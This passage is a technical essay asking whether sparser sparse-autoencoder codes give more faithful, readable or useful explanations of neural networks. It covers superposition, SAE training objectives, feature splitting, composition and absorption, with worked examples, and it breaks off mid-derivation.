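# Does a Sparser Code Give a More Faithful or More Useful Explanation of a Neural Network?

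## What is a sparse code, and why count its active units?

A sparse code describes something with a few elements chosen from a large set. Language works roughly this way, since a dictionary holds many thousands of words and a sentence needs perhaps a dozen of them. Neuroscientists proposed in the 1960s that brains encode information sparsely, and researchers in signal processing later developed similar methods for describing signals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, traces today's sparse codes for neural networks to both lines of work.

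Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal computations. They often rewrite the network's internal state at some point as a short list of active units, then work out what each unit stands for. They tend to treat a shorter list as a better explanation.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a vector of numbers called an activation. In some layers, each number is the output of one artificial neuron. Interpreting the vector one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to unrelated kinds of text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic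 citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Most current work looks for directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in the vector, and moving an activation along it can change many neurons at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite the classic example from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. On this view a feature, meaning a concept or variable that the network represents, corresponds to a direction $a_i$, and the activation $x$ is a weighted sum of such directions:

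$$x \approx \sum_i z_i a_i$$

The weight $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on that token. The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions, with weights that give their strength. The strong form covers every concept a model represents, while the weak form covers only some. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including features that span several interacting subspaces.

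Vectors with $m$ entries can point in at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network stores more than $m$ features by using directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition by training a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were active on most inputs, but stored extra ones along overlapping directions when each feature was rarely active. This overlap causes interference, which means that a reading of one feature also picks up some of the features that overlap with it.

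In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) store two on/off features in a single number by adding 1 if the first is on and subtracting 1 if the second is on. A total of 1 means that only the first is on, and −1 that only the second is. Zero is ambiguous, since both may be off or both on. If each feature is on independently with probability $p$, and a decoder always takes zero to mean "both off", it recovers a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance. This is 67% at $p = 0.25$ and 99% at $p = 0.01$, so sharing a number loses little information when the features are rare. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), a layer can hold a number of features exponential in its number of neurons, and the next layer can still read them off linearly.

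Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but for large language models it remains a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons can have other causes. If two features lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features even though the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues found another cause when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, yet the neurons still responded to several things. They explain this with an example of a single on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2$, about 0.69. So even under the most extreme sparsity, a network can achieve a lower loss with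 a neuron that responds to several features than with one that responds to a single feature.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a trained model, both the feature directions and their strengths are unknown. Even if we knew the directions, we would have to recover a long vector of strengths from a shorter vector of activations, and infinitely many solutions fit. Requiring all but a few strengths to be zero can narrow these to one. Finding the directions and strengths under this requirement is called sparse dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that solves this problem approximately, with little compute, by learning to rewrite a larger network's activations as a sparse code.

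The units of an SAE are called latents. Each latent has its own direction in activation space. The set of these directions is the dictionary, and the number of latents is the width. Bricken and colleagues, working on a layer of 512 neurons, tried widths from 512 to 131,072. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Whether a latent matches a feature of the network has to be tested.

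The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a vector $z$ with one value per latent:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ belongs to one latent. The encoder measures how far $x$ points along that row, adds an offset from $b_{\text{enc}}$, and passes the result through a function $\sigma$ that sets weak or negative results to zero. (Engineers call $\sigma$ the activation function, an unrelated use of the word.) The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of latent directions, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$:

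$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts all these numbers over a very large sample of activations, 8 billion in the case of Bricken and colleagues, to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises non-sparse codes, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Some designs add an auxiliary term to reactivate latents that have stopped firing.

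Suppose, for example, that there are three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The encoder and decoder both use these directions with no offsets, and $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An activation of length 1 along the first direction gives encoder readings of 1, −½ and −½. ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns the original activation exactly. When the first two features are both on at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the correct two latents fire, but at half the proper strength. When all three are on equally, the directions cancel and the activation is zero. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder of any kind can distinguish this case from one where no features are on.

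Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE over stronger dictionary learning methods partly because a stronger method might extract features that the model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE has about the same decoding power as one of the model's own layers.

### How SAE designs set the number of active latents

The natural choice for the penalty $S$ is the number of latents with non-zero values, called L0. Its average over tokens is the standard measure of how sparse a code is, with a lower L0 meaning a sparser code. But training lowers the loss through small adjustments, and L0 stays constant under small changes and then jumps, so it doesn't show which adjustments would reduce it. SAE designs differ mainly in how they work around this problem.

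The early design of Bricken and colleagues combines ReLU with an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values, which falls smoothly as the values fall. The penalty also makes active latents too weak, an effect known as shrinkage. For a single latent whose best value for reconstruction is $a$, training minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, and the minimum lies at $z = a - \lambda/2$. An SAE can also lower the penalty without switching any latent off, by halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every direction. Fixing the directions at unit length prevents this. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ before training but learns the resulting L0 only afterwards.

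Gao and colleagues dropped the sparsity penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is $k$ by construction. It is trained on reconstruction error, plus an auxiliary term to reduce dead latents. According to Barez and colleagues, commonly reported L0 values run from 32 to 150.

TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, no matter how much information the token carries. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore applied the limit to the whole batch, keeping the $n \times k$ largest values across $n$ tokens. The average is still $k$ active latents per token, but in their trained SAE the number for individual tokens ranged from one to more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch, so a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in its batch.

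*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, values above it pass through unchanged, and the penalty is L0 itself. In the one-latent case, keeping the latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss and dropping it adds $a^2$, so the best rule keeps it at full strength whenever $a$ exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$, which removes the shrinkage. To train the thresholds despite the jump, the method uses the values close to each threshold to estimate how the average loss would change if that threshold moved. As with an L1 penalty, L0 depends on $\lambda$, so reaching a target L0 usually takes several training runs, although the paper also describes a penalty on the distance from a chosen L0.

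### Reading a plot of sparsity against reconstruction

Most papers that introduce an SAE design support it with the same kind of plot. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, for instance, trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Google's Gemma 2 9B model and varied $\lambda$ or $k$ to get a range of sparsity levels. Each trained SAE is one point on the plot. The horizontal axis shows its L0, and the vertical axis shows either its reconstruction error or the rise in the model's next-token loss when the reconstruction replaces the true activation. Points from one design form a curve that slopes downwards, because more active latents allow a closer fit.

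Two designs can be compared by checking which has the lower reconstruction error at the same L0. Their dictionaries must be the same width, since a larger one makes a low error easier to reach. Moving along a single curve trades sparsity against error, and the plot doesn't show which point is best. Reconstruction becomes trivial at the dense end, as L0 nears the length of the activation vector, while at the sparse end an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct everything with one active latent and reveal no structure. There is also a proof that a wrong dictionary can look better on this plot than the right one.

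The results also depend on which measure is plotted on the vertical axis. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues got lower reconstruction error from BatchTopK than from JumpReLU at every sparsity level they tried, but lower next-token loss only at the sparsest, 16 active latents. Another common measure, loss recovered, is the share of the performance lost when zeros replace the activation that is restored by using the reconstruction instead. It can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because the zeros do enormous damage. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2% on this measure, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing budget.

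Gao and colleagues state that a better curve is not the goal, and Barez and colleagues add that gains on these measures do not reliably carry over to downstream tasks. We therefore need another reason to prefer a low L0.

### Why want few active latents?

One argument for a sparse code is that the network's features are sparse, so a code that reflects them should be sparse too. Few texts concern both tennis and algebraic geometry, and superposition is useful only when features are rarely active together. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) formalize this argument in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They postulate that there is a fixed dictionary in which every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ features. If the inputs combine those features richly enough, no other well-behaved dictionary can describe every activation with fewer than $K$ features, and any dictionary with fewer entries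 needs at least $2K$ on some inputs.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in SAEs of width 4,096 had counterparts in all five larger SAEs, up to width 131,072. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents, whereas principal component analysis, an older method without sparsity, mostly produced no shared components. This is decent evidence that SAEs find something stable, but Barez and colleagues report that SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their latents. The theorem also doesn't justify always preferring shorter lists, because it singles out a number, $K$, and gives no reason to go below it. For this argument to justify a low L0, someone would have to show that the network has a definite set of features,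 that few are active on each input, and that an SAE at the chosen L0 finds those features rather than some other sparse set.

Another argument for sparsity is that a reader can look through twenty active latents more easily than two hundred. This would hold even if the network had no features of its own. Rajamanoharan and colleagues state that a decomposition must be sparse to be interpretable. But the latents in a shorter list could each be harder to understand. Supporting the argument would require evidence that readers, human or machine, understand the code better as L0 falls.

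The remaining argument comes from the philosophy of science, where simplicity is a standard reason to prefer one theory over another. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities an explanation posits, conciseness is the number of bits needed to write it down, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. L0, the number of active latents, is a measure of parsimony, so it counts an elaborate latent the same as a plain one and ignores the size of the dictionary. Specifying which 20 latents are active takes about 118 bits with a dictionary of 512 entries and about 419 bits with one of 16 million, yet L0 is 20 in both cases. An appeal to simplicity would therefore have to show that L0 is the right measure and that the simpler code fits the activations as well as its rival.

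### Faithful, readable, useful

The three arguments are for different benefits, so "better" needs a separate definition for each. A code is faithful if it reflects what the model represents and computes. It is readable if a reader can understand it. It is useful if it improves performance on some task, such as detecting a concept or changing the model's behaviour.

Interpretability papers often use "faithful" more narrowly. For Rajamanoharan and colleagues it means a small approximation error. Shi and colleagues set out a wider scale of six claims about a feature. The lowest is that some decoder can extract information about the feature from the activation. The next three are that the method recovers the feature's value accurately, that it identifies the feature's actual direction, and that the model's behaviour is preserved when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The top two are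 that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the supposed pathway, and that the account predicts the outcome of changes it was never fitted to. A low reconstruction error can support the claim about replacement without identifying the direction.

The benefits can also move in opposite directions within a single experiment. As Gao and colleagues raised L0, descriptions based on token patterns fitted the latents less well, but single latents became better at picking out known concepts until the code became dense.

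Simplicity, in any of its versions, is only one of the properties an explanation should have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework lists several "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy is how well an explanation fits the data at hand. Fruitfulness is how well it succeeds on data not used to build it, and includes its usefulness in later tasks. Unification is how well it accounts for many observations together. An explanation should also be free of contradiction, falsifiable, and grounded in general laws where there are any. It should be hard to vary, so that no small change would make it fit the data better without adding complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between explanations.

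SAEs do reasonably well on some of these, since they make testable predictions and must use one dictionary for every activation at a layer. They are weaker at being hard to vary, for two reasons that L0 does not measure. Some latents help reconstruct the activation but barely affect the model's output, so they act as free parameters. Researchers also often widen the dictionary or allow more active latents without stating a reason.

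The preference for shorter lists assumes that, among SAEs of the same design and width trained on the same activations, those with lower L0 give more faithful, more readable and more useful codes. Each part of this assumption can be tested. The claim about faithfulness fails if, on artificial data with known features, the sparser SAE recovers those features less well. The claim about readability fails if people or language models, given a description of a latent, predict where it will fire no better for the sparser SAE than for the denser one. The claim about usefulness fails if detectors or interventions built on the sparser code perform worse. A more cautious version says only that, of two codes with equal reconstruction error, the one with fewer active latents is better. It fails if the code with fewer active latents has the wrong units.

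## Can a code become sparser by splitting or combining concepts?

An SAE can lower L0 without finding anything new in the activations. One way is composition, where a single latent represents a combination of separate features, such as "red and triangle", and fires in place of two latents. A related effect is feature splitting, where several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller dictionary. Splitting alone leaves L0 unchanged, since one latent still fires each time. But the narrow latents often also encode context. If latents for "'the' in mathematics" and "'the' in physics" replace a latent for the word "the", the SAE no longer needs a separate latent for the subject area, and L0 falls.

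### Two concepts, two codes

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) reduces the problem to two concepts, A and B. Each is on or off, and the activation is the sum of the directions, $v_A$ and $v_B$, of the concepts that are on. With one latent per concept, L0 is $p_A + p_B$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the concepts' frequencies. Alternatively, the SAE can learn three latents that never fire together: "A only", "B only" and "both", with $v_A + v_B$ as the direction for "both". An input with both concepts then needs one latent instead of two, so L0 drops to $p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$, where $p_{AB}$ is how often both are on. Both codes reconstruct every activation exactly, but by L0 the three-latent code is better if A and B ever occur together, even if they are unrelated.

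An ordinary encoder can compute the three-latent code. Suppose $v_A$ and $v_B$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and let $a$ and $b$ be the activation's components along them. The latents $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$, $\text{ReLU}(b-a)$ and $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ give 1, 0 and 0 when only A is on, and 0, 0 and 1 when both are. An L1 penalty also favours this code. If each latent's direction has length 1, the "both" latent needs a value of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, when A and B are both on, whereas separate latents for A and B need values that add up to 2.

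Ayonrinde and colleagues propose to judge codes by description length instead, which is the number of bits needed to transmit them. They require that a reader can understand each latent without reference to the others, a property they call independent additivity. So they count the bits for each latent separately and add them up. An on/off latent that fires with probability $p$ costs, on average,

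$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. If each concept is on 30% of the time, the two codes compare as follows:

| How often both are on | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (independent) | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1.76 | 1.92 |
| 20% (correlated) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.76 | 1.66 |

L0 falls in both cases, but description length falls only when the concepts are correlated. The break-even point is about 17% co-occurrence, a correlation of roughly 0.4. Above it, the concepts occur together often enough that giving the combination its own latent shortens the description.

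The extra bits in the independent case come entirely from sending the latents one by one. A joint code could use the fact that the three latents never fire together, and would then need 1.76 bits for either dictionary, because both carry the same information. Description length therefore favors latents that make sense on their own, which is close to what a reader wants.

Description length can also favour a code with a higher L0. Suppose that 30% of inputs concern animals and 10% concern birds. Separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" have an L0 of 0.3 and a description length of 1.19 bits. If the code instead uses a general "animal" latent, and transmits a "bird" latent only when "animal" is on, L0 rises to 0.4 but the description length falls to 1.16 bits. A sparsity penalty always favours the code without the general latent. This preference drives absorption, in which a general latent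 does not fire because a more specific one has fired.

But the code with the shortest description may still combine independent concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one per colour and one per shape, with two active on each input. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active. If every input has exactly one colour and one shape, chosen independently and with equal probability, the six-latent code has a description length of 5.5 bits and the nine-latent code has one of 4.5 bits. The nine-latent code is therefore both sparser and shorter to describe, even though colour and shape are independent.

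### One active unit per input

For a real SAE with $D$ latents, Ayonrinde and colleagues use an upper bound on the bits per token:

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Each active latent takes $B$ bits to encode its value and $\log_2 D$ bits to identify it. An SAE usually needs a wider dictionary (a larger $D$) to lower L0 at the same reconstruction error, so each active latent then takes more bits to encode.

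Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with $B = 7$. An ordinary SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs 1,405 bits per token. The dense activation, which is 768 numbers with no SAE, needs 5,376. The sparse extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible input of 128 tokens, so exactly one fires each time. They report 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but they multiplied $B$ by $\log_2 D$ where the formula adds them. Adding gives about 2,006. The ordinary SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin, and part of its advantage comes from explaining only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes lose nothing.

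The per-token figures also leave out the dictionary. That is reasonable for 25,000 directions used for billions of tokens, but a dictionary with one latent per input would have about $10^{602}$ entries, and these would make up most of the code's total description length.

Such a dictionary is a lookup table. No other code could beat it on the usual plot of sparsity against error, but a reader who knows what one latent stands for learns nothing about the others.

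Ayonrinde and colleagues found a milder version of this when they trained SAEs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They varied the width and L0, kept only SAEs with the same reconstruction error, and computed each one's description length with values rounded to about 5 bits. In the widest and sparsest SAEs, the latents looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. In the narrowest and densest, they looked like small fragments or diffuse patterns. The SAE with the shortest description lay between these, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The strokes are plausibly the best explanation, but Ayonrinde and colleagues judged this by eye, and the SAEs were trained on images, not on activations inside a network.

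*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses description length to compare ordinary SAEs with block-sparse codes, which activate small groups of directions together. On activations from the vision model DINOv3, block-sparse codes needed fewer bits than an ordinary SAE at every width and sparsity level tested, and descriptions were shortest with two to four directions per group. Most of the bits in a sparse code identify the active units, and it takes fewer bits to identify one group of four than four separate latents.

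### The early argument and its toy models

Soon after researchers began using SAEs on language models, Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that a sparsity penalty could lead an SAE to learn common combinations of features and miss rare features. In Till's example, an SAE has three latents for three features, and features 1 and 2 are much more common than feature 3. The SAE can give each feature its own latent, or it can use the third latent for "1 and 2 together" and leave out feature 3.

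The second option gives a lower loss when feature 3 is rare enough. Suppose that every feature has strength 1, that each active latent adds a penalty of 0.1, and that features 1 and 2 occur together in 10% of inputs. The combined latent then lowers the average penalty by 0.01. Each time feature 3 occurs, leaving it out adds 1 to the reconstruction error and removes 0.1 from the penalty, so the loss rises by 0.9. The SAE therefore does better without feature 3 if that feature occurs in fewer than about 1.1% of inputs. A wider dictionary has room for feature 3, but Till noted that an SAE might use the room for further combinations, such as the same two features in different proportions.

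Bricken and colleagues saw latents split as they widened their SAEs. At width 512, one latent represented "the" in mathematical prose. At width 16,384, there were separate latents for "the" in complex analysis and "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the network's true features are even finer, and that a small SAE summarises them. Till suggested instead that the network has one feature for "the" and others for each subject, and that the wider SAE had merely learned more combinations of them. Under either explanation, we would expect clusters of latents with similar meanings and directions, so finding such clusters doesn't show which is right.

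Till proposed a penalty on similar directions as a test. If the network's features point in nearly perpendicular directions, the penalty should break up the combinations without making reconstruction much worse. In a commenter's quick trial on a one-layer model, the penalty lowered the reconstruction score only from 0.846 to 0.828, while L0 stayed at about 17 or 18. That fits Till's account, but the trial didn't show whether the new latents were any closer to the network's features.

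Researchers soon tested the argument on a toy network whose features they had chosen. Every input had one feature from each of two pairs, like a colour and a shape, and the network compressed the four features into two numbers, with one pair at opposite ends of each axis. SAEs trained on the two numbers mostly learned combinations of features. In the first dataset, the two active features always had equal strength, so every activation lay along one of the diagonals. Critics objected that this made the diagonals the true features of the data, and the experimenters agreed that the diagonals weren't the features they had intended.

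In the second dataset the strengths varied independently, and the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly. But an exact code along the diagonals needs two active latents, the same as the intended code, and differs only in having a lower L1 penalty. If the strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the latents' values add up to 0.94 on average along the diagonals and to 1 along the original axes. The experiment is therefore better evidence about L1 penalties than about low L0. It also had no rare features, so it couldn't test Till's prediction that an SAE would miss them.

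*C$^{2}$R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to sparsity objectives that score each activation separately. These objectives don't reward an SAE for using the same latent whenever the same concept appears. The paper adds a penalty that encourages a consistent choice of latents across a batch, and reports less splitting and absorption without worsening reconstruction.

### Splitting and combination in GPT-2

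Researchers can tell whether an SAE has split a concept needlessly only if they know what the concept is. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used a task that researchers had already analysed in GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". The facts that matter are the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

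Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary by hand from these facts. For each possible value, such as "the repeated name is John", they averaged the activations of all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. Three active features were enough to approximate each activation well, and swapping one feature for another changed the corresponding fact in the model's computation. So a very sparse code with sensible units exists for this task.

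The SAEs they trained on the same task did not find it. In one part of the model, the SAEs split the order of the names, which has only two possible values, into ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with the same name order, the sets hardly overlapped, and no latent had a clear meaning. Similar latents appeared with new random seeds and new training data more often than expected by chance, so overfitting can't fully explain them.

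Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial activations scattered around two centres. An SAE with enough randomly chosen latents achieves a lower total loss than the obvious code of one latent per centre, whatever the weight of the L1 penalty and however much training data there is. They add that this need not be a failure, since the order of the names might not be part of the best sparse description of the model's state.

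To study splitting, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. A latent from the larger SAE counts as novel if its direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller one. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The others are called reconstruction latents, and they largely repeat what the smaller SAE already has.

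Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel relative to the smallest. One fired on the phrase "make sure" and had no similar latent in the smaller SAE. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so the larger dictionary captured some information that the smaller one lacked. When Leask and colleagues instead swapped in the reconstruction latents for their counterparts in the smaller SAE, L0 almost always fell. Some of these latents were splits of a single latent, while others resembled several latents of the smaller SAE at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

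Over the whole series, the two effects roughly cancelled. L0 rose from 35 at the smallest width to 44 at the largest, while reconstruction error fell by more than half. L0 alone would show little change, although the dictionary had gained new concepts and repackaged old ones.

### Is there a basic set of units?

If large dictionaries contain combinations of concepts, we should be able to split them into their parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. It represents each direction as a sum of about four "meta-latents" out of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein splits into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system splits into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian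 cities.

They tested these breakdowns by giving GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asking it to pick out the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also had close counterparts in an ordinary SAE of similar width trained directly on GPT-2's activations. So the latents of a large dictionary are, to some extent, sums of the latents of a small one.

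Leask and colleagues use these results to argue against the hope that SAEs will find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that cannot be broken down further. Small dictionaries are incomplete because larger ones contain novel latents, and large dictionaries have latents that break down into parts. They conclude that no single width gives the right units, and advise researchers to try several widths and choose the one that suits the task.

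The argument about small dictionaries is stronger than the one about large dictionaries. The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the latent directions, so the breakdowns miss almost half of how these directions differ. GPT-2 could also have a genuine Einstein feature whose direction lies near those for "scientist" and "German". In that case the breakdown would describe how the network arranges related features, and the Einstein latent would not be an artefact of the sparsity penalty.

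Peng and colleagues defend the idea of basic units. They attribute splitting to an SAE having too few latents, or being allowed too few active ones, to represent the network's features separately. They illustrate this with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and can use only a few words. The word "sidewalktree" would save space, but to describe a tree on its own, the person would need a second word meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" handle every case without requiring a larger vocabulary.

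They turn this into a theorem, the recovery principle. If the network has a fixed dictionary of features and the SAE's sparsity matches it, wider SAEs recover more of those features, starting with the most common. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, the theorem guarantees that an SAE with $m$ latents will recover only on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ of them, although simulated SAEs recovered many more.

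The theory seems to contradict the two-concept example, where a third latent always lowers L0, because the two make different assumptions about how features vary. Ayonrinde and colleagues assume that a concept is either on or off, so one latent can represent "both" exactly. Peng and colleagues assume that the strengths vary freely, and a single latent can't follow two independent strengths. If both strengths are uniform between 0 and 1 and the directions are perpendicular, the best combined latent fails to reconstruct an eighth of the activation's total squared length. How much an SAE gains from composition in a real network therefore depends on how much the strengths of co-occurring features vary and how heavily the SAE penalises an extra active latent.

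The theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting will return when the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues tested this on their two embedding models with three hierarchies: the first letters of words, cities within countries and continents, and the classification of living things. For each category, they looked for the single latent that best detected it. At every level of every hierarchy, average detection was best at one of the two largest dictionary widths, 65,536 or 131,072.

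Words beginning with "a" show the whole cycle. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning on which the best latent for "a" fired:

| Width | Active latents | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

By the middle width, the SAE represented "a" mostly through separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each of their directions included part of the direction for "a". At the largest width, the SAE had a general latent for "a" and specific latents for the longer beginnings.

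The number of active latents changes along with the width in this table, and it matters more than the width. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents as well, the dip in the middle disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active latents. This is direct evidence against treating a lower L0 as better, since the SAEs with fewer active latents lost the general concept. But raising the number from 32 to 128 at width 4,096 also reduced the share of latents with counterparts in all larger SAEs, from 73% to 59% on one model and from 69% to 64% on the other.

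These results may also explain why Leask and colleagues found so many combinations. Their dictionaries grew 128-fold while L0 stayed near 40, so the largest ones would have too few active latents if Peng and colleagues' theory is right. But Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, and they suggest testing activations like those Leask and colleagues studied next. No one has yet widened a language model's dictionary and raised L0 with it to see whether general latents return.

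### When splitting helps a reader

A split helps when it separates things a reader would want to keep apart. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on Google's embedding model. In the SAE of width 4,096, one latent fired on the word "transform", electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had a separate latent for each. Splitting can also reveal a distinction nobody had thought to look for. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. In a larger dictionary, this latent split into latents for letters, digits and encoded text.

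Splitting a concept doesn't help when the pieces differ in ways that mean nothing to a reader, as with the ten or more latents for the order of two names. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the example of dozens of latents for the letter "P" in different contexts, which take up space in the dictionary without explaining more. Each latent may be easy to describe, but a reader who wants to know whether the network has detected a "P" must find and check them all.

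The effect of splitting a concept therefore depends largely on whether the code keeps the general latent. The largest dictionary of Peng and colleagues has a latent for food, a narrower one for potatoes and a still narrower one for hash browns, so readers can choose the level of detail they need. This code has a higher L0 than one with only the narrowest latents, because a text about hash browns activates all three.

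One commenter on Till's post argued that too much splitting is better than too little, because researchers can trace a computation through small pieces of a feature, while a latent that mixes unrelated concepts is hard to use. Till replied that an SAE that uses its latents for combinations of features may leave out rare features. The commenter's argument also holds only if researchers can tell which pieces belong together, but the name-order latents in GPT-2 had no clear meaning by which to group them.

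## Why do general features fail to fire when a specific one is present?

In many SAEs, a latent that fires on words beginning with S fails to fire on "short" because a latent for that specific word fires instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect absorption in *A is for Absorption*. The direction of the "short" latent gains a component of the "starts with S" direction, so it adds both to the reconstruction. The encoder row of the general latent gains a negative component along "short", which keeps that latent off. The reconstruction stays the same, but one latent fires instead of two.

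Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which one feature (the child) occurs only when another (the parent) does. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, and a labrador is always a dog. Such hierarchies are common in language. When a general latent for S-words fails to fire on some of them, the failure is hard to notice, because someone who looks through the latent's strongest examples sees only S-words it fired on.

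### A parent and a child in a toy model

Chanin and colleagues made artificial activations from four features with perpendicular directions, each either off or on at strength 1. One feature, the parent, was on in 25% of inputs, and each of the other three was on in 5%. They trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. Then they made one of the rarer features, the child, occur only together with the parent, still in 5% of inputs. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features, but the parent latent no longer fired when the child was present, and the child latent's direction became the sum of the parent and child feature directions.

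With separate latents, the pair averages 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 active latents per input. With absorption, the parent latent fires only on the 20% of inputs that have the parent alone, so the average is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. Both codes reconstruct every input perfectly.

A hierarchy allows the same reduction in L0 as composition, but without adding a third latent to the dictionary. The child feature never occurs without its parent, so two latents are enough, one for the parent alone and one for both together. This also helps explain why the SAE learned the independent features cleanly, since with four latents for four features, it had no extra latent for a combination.

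Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty favours absorption by varying its degree, $\delta$, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Let $f_p$ and $f_c$ be the directions of parent and child. The encoder reads the parent latent along $f_p - \delta f_c$ and the child latent along $f_c$. The decoder uses $f_p$ for the parent latent and $f_c + \delta f_p$ for the child latent. If only the parent is on, its latent fires at 1. If both are on, the parent latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the child latent at 1, and the decoder returns

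$$(1-\delta)f_p + (f_c + \delta f_p) = f_p + f_c$$

So the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, while the average L1 penalty is

$$p_{\text{both}}(2-\delta) + p_{\text{parent only}}$$

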